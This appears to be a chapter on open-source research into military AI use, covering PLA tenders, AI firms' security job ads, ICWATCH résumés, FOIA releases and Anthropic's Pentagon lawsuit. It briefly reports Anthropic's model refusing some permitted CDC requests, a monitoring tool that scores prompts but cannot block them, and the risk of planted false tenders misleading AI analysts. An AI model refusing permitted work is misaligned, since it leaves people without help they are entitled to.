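Researchers writing up tenders can easily forget that a request doesn't prove delivery. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick put their evidence on hardware under the heading "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips", but that evidence consists of requests. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support modelling work with two Chinese language models. US export controls cover the H100, so a supplier might well have failed to deliver. The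 request is therefore weaker evidence of possession than a request for a camera that any shop in Beijing sells. McFaul and Bresnick do say later that their documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

Public evidence shows that the PLA has used robot dogs, but not that it has packs of autonomous ones. In November 2024 it issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had fulfilled it, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. State media had also shown armed robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree in military drills, but a soldier may have been steering each one. The tender shows that the PLA wanted dogs that could work together, which may mean that the ones it already had could not.

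### How far contract awards close the gap

CSET's award study provides some of the missing information. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Each notice names the winner, and about three-quarters give the price. Altogether, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

State-owned defence companies and military-linked universities dominated the top of the list, but smaller firms with no declared state ownership won more contracts in total than either group. Of these firms, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System". The notice for such a contract is good evidence that the PLA chose a supplier and agreed to buy, but it doesn't show whether the system arrived, whether it worked or whether a unit uses it.

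Dividing the 2,857 awards by the more than 9,000 tenders doesn't give the share of tenders that succeeded. Some awards are sole-source purchases, which had no open competition. Some tenders are early announcements of an intention to buy, so one project may appear more than once. The award data also lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023, and the PLA may not publish some awards.

Outsiders need to match individual tenders to individual awards, and neither CSET study describes doing this. They could compare the buyer, project title, budget and dates. The titles can be unhelpful, since many replace a name with "a certain", as in "a Certain Type of UAV". But even a few hundred reliable matches would show what share of tenders lead to a purchase, how long that takes, and which kinds of project tend to fail.

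The 2,090 awards with prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is only slightly more than the US Army has committed under the three contracts covering its Maven software. Since China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, it is much more likely that most of the PLA's AI spending is hidden from the public than that the PLA spends so little on AI.

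The number of awards rose 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues, who incorrectly give the increase as 16%, conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI procurement. The number could also have risen because units published more of their awards, or because suppliers added fashionable words to their descriptions of ordinary products.

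Successful projects may also be harder to follow, because, as McFaul and colleagues note, a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only or unpublished ones. If a unit buys a small prototype and then publishes nothing more about it, the project may have failed, or the PLA may have moved it into secret procurement because it succeeded.

Observers need a lot of evidence beyond the tenders to learn how the PLA uses what it buys. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden, for example, won six AI-related contracts, and the PLA Rocket Force has flown its TB-001 drone on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The flights show that the PLA uses the company's drone, but not that the drone carries anything the PLA bought under those contracts.

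### Chinese models named in tenders

Since early 2025, reports have focused on tenders that name a specific language model, most often one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Jamestown found dozens of these tenders in six months. A Reuters investigation published around the same time counted about a dozen from PLA-affiliated organisations that year, according to Taiwan News (2025). Reuters acknowledged in its report in BusinessWorld that it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

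Jamestown also found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, so some of the evidence shows purchases and not just requests for bids. But the contracts it describes for 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners, are all for AI hardware, and a server that can run DeepSeek can also run many other things.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that also drew on PLA notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of these notices. One, from May, required four families of Chinese models to work on an internal military network with no internet access. That notice is unusually close to evidence about a closed network, but it describes a future requirement. According to IANS, the committees identified no live operation in which the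 PLA had used DeepSeek. Their report has a classified annex, so members of Congress may know more.

The same article mentions a notice of 10 July, apparently 2026, for a cyber range (a practice environment for hackers and defenders) where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a cyber-range notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. A second unit may have copied the wording, one of the dates may be wrong, or the first unit may have had to repeat its tender, which would suggest that its first attempt failed. An outsider with the original documents could probably settle this in minutes.

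CSET, Jamestown and the committees all rely on PLA notices, so their agreement makes it more likely that the notices exist, but not that the systems do. Papers and patents offer a partial check. A Reuters review of more than 80 of them, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models. Papers at least describe work that researchers say they have done. But Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warns that organisations developing or selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

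The absence of a tender is weak evidence that a unit isn't using an AI model. DeepSeek and several of its competitors let anyone download their models, so a unit with suitable computers could install one without buying anything.

### Sources that disappear

Chinese official documents often disappear from the web. Brussee and von Carnap (2024) found in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* that 22% of links to policy documents stopped working within two years of publication. Most broke for ordinary reasons, such as a website redesign. The site still worked but the document was gone in only 2% of cases. A missing tender is therefore weak evidence that somebody wanted to hide it.

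Some restrictions are deliberate, though. In 2023 CSET researchers wrote in Time that China had cut off foreign access to much of its public data, including contracts and patents. The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions, and CSET acknowledged being among the think tanks named. According to BNN Bloomberg, one study that drew Beijing's attention used thousands of purchasing records to examine the PLA's access to American chips.

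If researchers publish their sources, officials may cut off access to them, but nobody else can check the work without knowing the sources. As with US contract records, saving copies promptly at least preserves the evidence.

### Could the tenders be misleading on purpose?

Chinese officials have known since at least 2023 that foreigners read these records, so they could in principle plant false ones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an essay in which the CSET researchers warn that armed forces might flood public sources with false signals to deceive an opponent's AI. A language model sorting tenders would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

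The Chinese military seems unlikely to have planted thousands of false tenders. Real Chinese companies read them and spend money preparing bids, and they would soon notice if nobody ever won. The tenders also include dull details, such as number-plate readers, that would be strange to invent for foreign analysts. A handful of false tenders on sensitive subjects would be much easier to plant and harder to spot.

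Selective publication is a more realistic worry. Brussee and von Carnap expect China's public information to become more "curated", with many sources left open because they serve a political purpose. The PLA could mislead outsiders without publishing anything false, by revealing its requests for submarine detection while keeping its failures and its best projects secret.

Several checks would help to expose a planted tender:

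- A real project should usually lead to an award, a cancellation or a new tender. A group of dramatic tenders with no follow-up would be suspicious.
- The winner should be a real company with staff and products suited to the work.
- The budget and deadline should fit the request. Nobody can build a worldwide submarine-tracking network in four months for $200,000.
- The same office should also be buying ordinary things, such as cables and furniture.

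None of these checks would detect whether somebody was choosing which tenders foreigners could see. To test for that, researchers need archives made before the documents disappeared, so that they can compare the deleted tenders with those still online, by subject and by buyer. If requests for American chips had vanished much more often than requests for cameras, that would be good evidence of deliberate selection.

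## Reading job advertisements and résumés

An AI company that works on secret systems needs staff with security clearances, and its job advertisements can reveal more than its press releases. This is partly because US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, forbid a contractor to use its own clearance for "advertising or promotional purposes" but let it advertise jobs that require a clearance.

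Résumés come from people who have already done the work. They sometimes name a tool, a unit and the dates, which job advertisements rarely do. However, collecting them also means collecting information about individuals.

### From a careers page to usable data

Postings tend to disappear once a company fills or cancels a job, so researchers should save each one and note the date. OpenAI's careers pages don't show when a job was posted, but copies on other sites sometimes do. For example, the investment firm Glynn Capital's job board lists OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025) with the date 1 August 2025. Anthropic's recruitment software has a public data feed with better dates. Its entry for *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) gives the times of first publication (20 August) and the latest change (the next day), as well as the department, the offices and a job number, which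 helps to spot duplicates.

The next step is to record the clearance, customers, location and duties in each posting, then group the postings by duties. The other details can mislead. That security engineer may work in Washington, but the job is to protect the staff's laptops, phones and accounts. Anthropic has also asked for a TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret with access to SCI) for a job that involves writing policy proposals. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* belongs to Global Affairs, the department that deals with policymakers. Part of the job of Anthropic's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* was to support tests, run with government agencies, of whether the company's models pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks. A search for "clearance" or "national security" would group these jobs with those of engineers who install models for intelligence agencies.

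Counts from different years are comparable only if they use the same definition. Information Age's *Don't put your security clearance on LinkedIn* reports that Australia's security service, ASIO, found 22,000 revealing profiles on professional networking sites in 2021 and nearly 16,000 in 2023. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reports that ASIO found more than 35,000 in 2025. The 2023 figure counts people who declared a clearance, while the 2025 figure counts anyone whose profile indicated access to sensitive information, so much of the rise between those years may come from the broader definition.

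### Epoch AI's count of government sales jobs

The best model for this work is a study from the research group Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). It sorted by type the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind had open in early March. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

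OpenAI and Anthropic each had 10 open jobs selling to government customers, including civilian agencies and state and local governments. Only one of OpenAI's jobs and two of Anthropic's were specifically for national security. xAI had one job selling to the US government and two, based in London and Dubai, selling to foreign governments.

Denain and Hutcheson conclude that government sales seem to be an important priority, but the numbers are small. They put OpenAI's 21 chip-related jobs at 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in all and about 200 in sales. Government therefore accounted for roughly one sales job in twenty. They give no government figures for the previous year, so the study can't show whether the companies were increasing this kind of hiring.

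Job postings can mislead observers of secret work. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or it may not exist yet. One posting may lead to one hire, ten or none. Google DeepMind's postings reveal little about sales because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini. Similarly, Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, whose openings for cleared engineers don't appear on Anthropic's careers page.

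### OpenAI's postings for secret work

Individual postings can show much more than a count of postings does. OpenAI advertised for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* to run security for its work involving sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and special access programs (SAPs). The manager will set up and operate secure facilities, control which employees have access to which programs, and apply DD Forms 254, which set the security terms of classified contracts. Applicants must already have SCI access and a current polygraph test.

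OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community* will manage projects for intelligence agencies from the first discussions to everyday use. The posting names the CIA, the NSA and four other agencies. It lists possible uses of AI, such as producing intelligence reports, deciding what to collect and analysing cyber threats, but doesn't link any of them to a particular agency.

Three other jobs, all at OpenAI, cover related steps. The *Federal Account Director, Intelligence Community* sells to the agencies, the *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* builds applications alongside government customers, and the *Personnel Security Specialist* handles the clearances. The table shows how explicit some of the wording is.

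| Job | Wording | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security manager | "OpenAI's Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) and Special Access Programs (SAP)" | OpenAI is building the capacity for compartmented work | Which program, which model and what use |
| Delivery lead | "ODNI, CIA, NSA, DIA, NGA, NRO" | OpenAI wants to work with these six agencies | Which of them are already customers |
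| Delivery lead | "production deployment" | OpenAI wants to get beyond trials | Whether any agency has done so |
| Account director | "classified contract vehicles" | OpenAI expects some sales to go through secret contracts | Whether it has won any |
| Clearance specialist | "high-volume operational queue" | OpenAI has, or expects, many requests for staff access | How many staff have clearances and what they work on |

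The federal rules make these postings somewhat stronger evidence. A company can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it because the company needs access to classified information. The company also can't request clearances just to keep a reserve of cleared staff. A long queue of requests would therefore suggest that somebody in government has particular work in mind. But a sponsor can act while companies are still bidding, so even a cleared company may not have won a contract.

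The postings show that OpenAI is preparing to work with intelligence agencies and on compartmented programs, which the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement about its classified networks did not cover.

The wording of OpenAI's postings has also changed. In August 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to develop an industrial security program and build secure facilities, without mentioning Special Access Programs (SAPs) by name. In a more junior posting that was online by June 2026, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, OpenAI asked for experience with SAP customers. The senior posting refers to SCI and SAP work as OpenAI's own. OpenAI seems to be moving from plans to operations, but the evidence is thin. The two later pages are undated, so their order is uncertain, and a new recruiter may have written more openly. The 2025 posting also listed experience as a "CPSO", a security officer for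 such programs, so OpenAI may have had SAP work in mind from the start.

A small security team is poor evidence that a company's AI is rarely used in secret work, as Anthropic's hiring shows. In about August 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist* to look after staff on classified military and intelligence contracts. The specialist would be only the "second hire" on the industrial security team since it began. A researcher who ranked Anthropic and OpenAI by their security jobs might have put OpenAI well ahead, although Claude was running on classified networks before the Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI.

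### Secret program names on LinkedIn

In June 2013 the Washington Post published the code names of several NSA surveillance programs, including MARINA, MAINWAY and NUCLEON. A technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union then searched for those names in the LinkedIn profiles of people in Maryland, where the NSA is based. One profile, quoted in Techdirt's *Discovering Names Of Secret NSA Surveillance Programs Via LinkedIn* (2013), listed more than 20 tools, including the unfamiliar TRAFFICTHIEF and WEBCANDID.

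The search worked because people list the tools they know alongside each other, so one known name leads to several unknown ones. About a month later, the press revealed that TRAFFICTHIEF was a database of metadata (such as who contacted whom, and when) from particular surveillance targets.

Working out what a program does is harder. In *What LinkedIn says about NSA spy programs*, Lord tried to infer this from job descriptions. One person described using Marina to track targets and study their daily routines, which is fairly good evidence of what Marina was for. Lord also found that profiles mentioned XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic, more than any other program. That doesn't show it had the most users, because staff may have felt freer to mention it.

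Some apparent code names may not be code names. Gizmodo (2013) suggested that "OCTAVE" on these profiles might be a risk-management method. The profiles also come disproportionately from careless people. Kyzer, writing on a recruitment site for people with clearances, pointed out that NSA guidelines told staff not to name classified programs on their résumés. A program's absence from LinkedIn is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

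Outsiders can sometimes use a LinkedIn profile to get an official document. Slashdot's *After LinkedIn Clues, FOIA Nets New Details On NSA's ANCHORY Program* (2013) reports that in July 2013 somebody followed up such a clue with a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for government records. The NSA released details of ANCHORY, a database of intelligence reports, so outsiders no longer had to rely on the profile.

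### ICWATCH

In May 2015 the group Transparency Toolkit released ICWATCH, a searchable database of more than 27,000 LinkedIn profiles of people in intelligence work. Its software searched for known code names, agencies and technical terms, including some that journalists suggested, according to Vice's *This Database Gathers the Resumes of 27,000 Intelligence Workers*. Most of the people worked for contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Lockheed Martin, not for the NSA.

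The number of people who reported working with databases of intercepted communications rose sharply from 2008 and dipped slightly from 2013. This may reflect real hiring, but anyone who retired before LinkedIn became popular would be missing from the early years. After the 2013 leaks, employees also had a new reason to leave such work off their profiles.

Other findings were partly guesswork. One profile mentioned a program called PENNANTRACE, and another job description called it an "airborne collection platform". One of ICWATCH's creators thought it involved surveillance drones. "Airborne" fits that theory, but crewed aircraft also intercept signals.

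The case closest to AI concerned SKYNET, an NSA program that used machine learning to analyse travel data from phone companies. The same creator described the case that December in *Collect It All*, a talk at the 32C3 conference. A linguist's profile listed several of the databases behind SKYNET, along with a language from the region the program mainly targeted. The creator was unsure whether the linguist had worked on SKYNET or on something similar. Analysts on many other projects could have used the same databases, so the profile could show that the linguist had access to the data, but not that they had used the machine-learning program.

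The talk also mentioned a résumé that listed XKeyscore under a job from 2004 or 2005, at least two years before the earliest mention Lord had found. The date is uncertain because people write résumés afterwards and may call an old system by its newer name.

### Does collecting résumés put people at risk?

Critics of ICWATCH objected that it exposed individuals to harassment and helped foreign spies. Its creators replied that people had posted the information themselves and that the database only made it easier to search. Techdirt's *Transparency Watch Releases Searchable Database Of 27,000 US Intelligence Workers* largely agreed with the creators, but acknowledged that the database probably included some people who did not belong there and that it might put others in danger.

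The reply is fairly convincing when applied to foreign intelligence services. ASIO's head said in 2025 that spies from several countries "routinely and relentlessly trawl" networking sites, so a well-funded agency probably learned little from ICWATCH. The reply is less convincing when applied to an angry stranger or a small armed group, who might never have done the searches themselves but could now find thousands of names, employers and photographs in one place.

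ICWATCH's treatment of people who tried to withdraw is harder to defend. By December 2015, 1,030 people, about 4% of the original group, had taken down their profiles. ICWATCH kept its copies and marked which profiles their owners had removed or made private. In the 32C3 talk, the creator recalled noticing one man because he had deleted his résumé. The creator had also shown an audience family photographs from Facebook, which taught the public nothing about surveillance programs. The project's team received death threats too, and it moved the database to WikiLeaks so that nobody could force the team to remove the data.

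The creator argued in the same talk that institutions are made up of people, so researchers who ignore the traces employees leave will miss part of what the institution does. This is a good reason to read résumés, but not to publish them with names attached.

Researchers studying secret uses of AI can learn a lot from companies' job advertisements, which don't identify employees. When only a résumé can answer a question, such as whether a fleet headquarters used Tidemark, they can publish the names of the tool and unit, and the dates, if these don't identify the person, and then look for an official record that confirms them. If they need only a total, they can publish the number without the names, as ASIO did.

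## Company statements and documents released in lawsuits

A company's lawyers and press officers decide what its press statements disclose and omit, whereas its job advertisements are meant for applicants and reveal information about secret work mostly by accident. Lawsuits and Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests can force the release of some of what press statements omit. In 2026, they forced the release of documents about several Pentagon AI contracts, which outsiders can use to check some of the companies' statements.

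Those contracts became news because of a dispute over Anthropic's ban on military customers using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The fullest public account of the relationship is now Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

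### What companies and the Pentagon volunteer

OpenAI reportedly finalised an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's order. A day later it published a post insisting that the agreement had clauses against using its technology for domestic surveillance, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Outsiders would need the full contract to settle the disagreement, because both companies had a stake in it. OpenAI was defending a deal that its chief executive called "definitely rushed", and Anthropic had just lost one.

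The Pentagon's May 2026 list of eight companies with agreements for its classified networks shows which companies it wanted to announce that day, not all the AI on those networks. Palantir is not on the list, although it makes the Maven Smart System. Anthropic isn't on it either, but Claude may still have been in use. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had given staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and only 57 of those days had passed.

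Companies also stress different things to different audiences. On 5 March, Amodei assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In court, Anthropic said that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns only the legal reach of the designation, while the second also accounts for frightened customers and Hegseth's wider order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. But anyone who had read only the first would have badly underestimated the possible harm to Anthropic's business.

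### Refusals, denials and findings of "no evidence"

A refusal to comment is informative only if the company sometimes answers. If the maker of Tidemark, the invented ship-ranking program, denies three false reports about it and then declines to comment on a fourth, the fourth is probably true. By contrast, when reporters asked about Claude's reported use in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela, Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used the model in any particular operation, classified or not. It would presumably have given the same answer if nobody had used Claude, so the refusal is not evidence either way.

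A company that issues a narrow denial is answering a slightly different question from the one a reporter asked. If a newspaper reports that a program called Tidemark chose which boats the Navy boarded, the program's maker might reply that "Tidemark does not make boarding decisions". This could be true even if an officer approved the program's first choice within two seconds. Readers can find what the company has not denied by writing down the original allegation and crossing out whatever the denial covers.

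OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement allowed "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. This wording doesn't rule out surveillance of foreigners or of particular Americans, or using the models to propose targets that a person then approves. The spokesman may have been following the contract's wording, so these gaps aren't admissions. But he was describing what the agreement forbids, and the public still doesn't know what the military has done with the models.

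The value of a "no evidence" finding depends on how likely the search was to detect misuse if there was any. For example, an outsider might think there is a 50% chance that a military customer has misused a company's product. The company then reviews its files and finds no evidence. If the review had a 90% chance of catching real misuse, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, because the company sees so little of what the customer does, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

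### What a supplier can see

Anthropic sees very little of what its military customers do. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. Claude reached the military through Palantir and Amazon. Anthropic supplies a finished model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic can't alter the model, shut it down or read what staff type into it. To update it, the company has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

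A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare was therefore only a promise in a contract. If a unit had broken it, someone would probably have had to tell Anthropic.

This account comes from Anthropic's own sworn evidence, and it helped the company's case, because a supplier that can't access its model can't sabotage it during a battle. Anthropic made the same argument to a federal appeals court in April, denying that it had any "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the Pentagon runs the systems in question and had good reason to contradict the company. In March its lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.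 By August they had largely dropped the claim of "backdoor" access, though they still argued that the company might tamper with a model before delivering it. Because an opponent that knew the facts largely gave up the point, the account is much better established than if it had appeared only in an Anthropic press release.

Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. With so little access, he would probably have had to say the same whether or not it had, so his answer is weak evidence either way.

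Suppliers do learn some things from complaints, invoices and conversations. In 2025 Anthropic found out that its ordinary commercial model was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. How much a supplier can learn depends on its position:

| Supplier | Example | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
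|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling through a partner | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | Which models it delivered, and customers' feedback | Prompts, answers and risk scores |
| Cloud host | Microsoft, with Israel's defence ministry | How much storage and which services the customer uses, and where | What the stored files contain |
| Developer with engineers on site | OpenAI, under its February 2026 agreement | Whatever its engineers see at work | Anything the engineers lack clearance for |

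Security clearances complicate the last row. An engineer at a military headquarters may know exactly how a unit uses a model but be forbidden to tell colleagues who lack the right clearance. A spokesperson could then say in good faith that the company has no information.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests about Israel's use of its technology, Microsoft said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm it hired had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

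On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August.

In late September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files.

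Smith didn't say which elements the evidence supported, and business records could hardly have supported all of them. An invoice can show that a ministry stored an enormous amount of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consisted of civilians' phone calls. Microsoft's decision to cut off the services is stronger evidence, because companies don't lightly disable part of a military customer's account. Its managers probably found the report credible, but they were also under pressure from staff and may have acted on a suspicion.

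The September finding doesn't strictly contradict the one from May, which concerned targeting and harm and did not address the storage of intercepted calls. Microsoft's May statement was not a general all-clear. The two reviews used much the same kind of evidence, and many of the relevant invoices and emails were probably already in Microsoft's files in May. By August, however, the reviewers knew which unit, service and type of data to look for.

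Smith credited the Guardian with this, writing that its reporting relied partly on sources outside Microsoft who had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft was describing a rule it had chosen to follow, whereas Anthropic has no technical means of reading the Pentagon's prompts.

Reporters can ask a supplier about facts that its own business records would show. If they ask "Is the army misusing your product?", the company can easily reply that it has no evidence of misuse. If they ask "Did the ministry's storage in your Dutch data centres grow tenfold in 2023?", the accounts department can answer, and a refusal is at least easier to interpret.

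### Requesting documents under FOIA

FOIA covers federal agencies in the executive branch but not Congress or a company's own files, so a request for an AI contract has to go to the agency that signed it. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The requester describes the records closely enough for staff to find them. A contract number is best. It also helps to name the parts wanted, such as the statement of work, the list of deliverables and every amendment. For classified work, the requester can also ask for the DD Form 254, the security form mentioned in OpenAI's job advertisements, which is often unclassified itself.
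2. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and may take ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often miss the deadline by months or years.
3. If the agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency. If the agency simply misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court.
4. In court, the agency has to justify whatever it withholds. The judge often sets a timetable for releasing documents in batches, and may order the agency to list each withheld document with the reason (a "Vaughn index") or may read the disputed pages in private.
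5. The agency releases whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts and marks each deletion with the number of the exemption it relied on.

A lawsuit often speeds up the agency's response, even if the judge never rules on any deletions, because the agency must then meet a court deadline. A requester who substantially wins can also recover legal fees.

FOIA has nine exemptions. Five of them matter most for military AI:

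| Exemption | What it protects | What it may hide in an AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The network, the mission and the unit |
| 3 | Information that another law protects | Intelligence sources and methods, and companies' proposals |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Prices, technical details and staffing |
| 5 | Internal advice and drafts | Officials' arguments about which terms to accept |
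| 6 | Personal privacy | Names and contact details |

Two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act make it particularly hard to learn about these contracts. One covers information that other laws protect. The military bought the four developers' prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, and a law on those agreements protects for five years the proposals and confidential technical information that companies submit. Under the other, Exemption 4, an agency normally has to consult a company before releasing its business information, and the company can object or sue to stop the release. The deletions in an AI contract may therefore reflect what the developer wanted to hide as much as what the military did.

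An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a "Glomar" response, after a ship the CIA used for a secret salvage operation in the 1970s. Like a company's policy of never commenting, this response is poor evidence that the record exists. The CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies don't have to search many of their operational files, so they may hold relevant records even if they reply that they found none.

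The exemption an agency cites for a redaction helps show what kind of information was removed. If it cites Exemption 1 for a paragraph in a routine software contract, someone has decided that the paragraph is classified. If it cites only Exemption 4, the hidden text is more likely to be a price or a technical detail.

### The four developers' contracts

In September 2026 The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages it obtained through a FOIA suit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later amendments. The official announcements at the time contained little beyond the companies' names and the maximum value of each agreement, $200 million.

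The agreements cover more than access to a model. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on what their current and future models could do, and join it in tabletop exercises. The Pentagon could give them test data, its plans for adopting AI and briefings on military missions. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. The companies were to forecast the risks of their own future models, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised as a conflict of interest.

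The amendment that OpenAI signed on 27 February provides for its engineers to work inside the military and help government staff install and use its system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. This only permits deployment, so engineers may not have gone. But the amendment shows that both sides expected the models to be useful close to operations, which OpenAI's job advertisements and the Pentagon's May list only suggested.

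Some claims in The Intercept's article go further than the contract passages it quotes. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that under the terms, engineers were helping to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The quoted passages mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Targeting may well fall under one of these headings or in a deleted passage, but the quotations don't establish that. The article also says that the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks, which is plausible but can't be established from the contracts alone.

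The government redacted the parts that would help most with these questions. As the project grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables but blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. The argument over whether OpenAI's safeguards are real or "safety theater" remains open because outsiders can't read the section most likely to settle it.

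The Intercept notes that none of the documents it received for Google or xAI contain an oversight section. However, OpenAI's was the only agreement for classified networks in the release, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies, so the release can't be used to tell whether they accepted less oversight than OpenAI.

Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts, which the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. Both thereby acknowledged that the drafts are genuine, and neither denied that the Pentagon made the request. The drafts are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they provide no evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

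Even if the final contract has no such clause, the model may refuse less often, since a developer can train a more compliant version for a customer without promising to do so. The disease-control agency encountered refusals because it was using Anthropic's commercial model instead of Claude Gov. A log of test prompts and refusals would be far better evidence of how often the model refuses than the contract.

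The release, which may have been a mistake, was lucky for outsiders because agencies normally withhold drafts under Exemption 5. But that exemption applies poorly to drafts exchanged with a company negotiating in its own interest. A requester seeking the other developers' agreements could reasonably ask for drafts and emails as well as the signed versions.

### What Anthropic's lawsuits disclosed

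Each side in a lawsuit has a motive to put facts on record because it wants to win, whereas FOIA requesters receive only what remains after redaction. The Pentagon had to file the documents behind its decision, and Anthropic's managers gave sworn statements about their work for the government. Many of these filings are free to read in the online archive RECAP, including a four-volume, 422-page appendix filed in the appeals court. Sworn statements and exhibits are usually more useful than the briefs in which lawyers argue from them.

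Much of what emerged is about where Claude was available and what the military could do with it. US intelligence and defence agencies had used the model since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules allowed military customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. These rules are more explicit about what Anthropic was willing to permit than anything in its job advertisements.

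The orders to stop using Claude also partly showed which agencies had been using it. An official at the State Department told colleagues to "strip them out as a sub", which suggests that Claude had reached the department through another contractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, which implies that such work was under way. The evidence is weaker for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which only turned down a request to authorise Claude, so its staff may never have had it.

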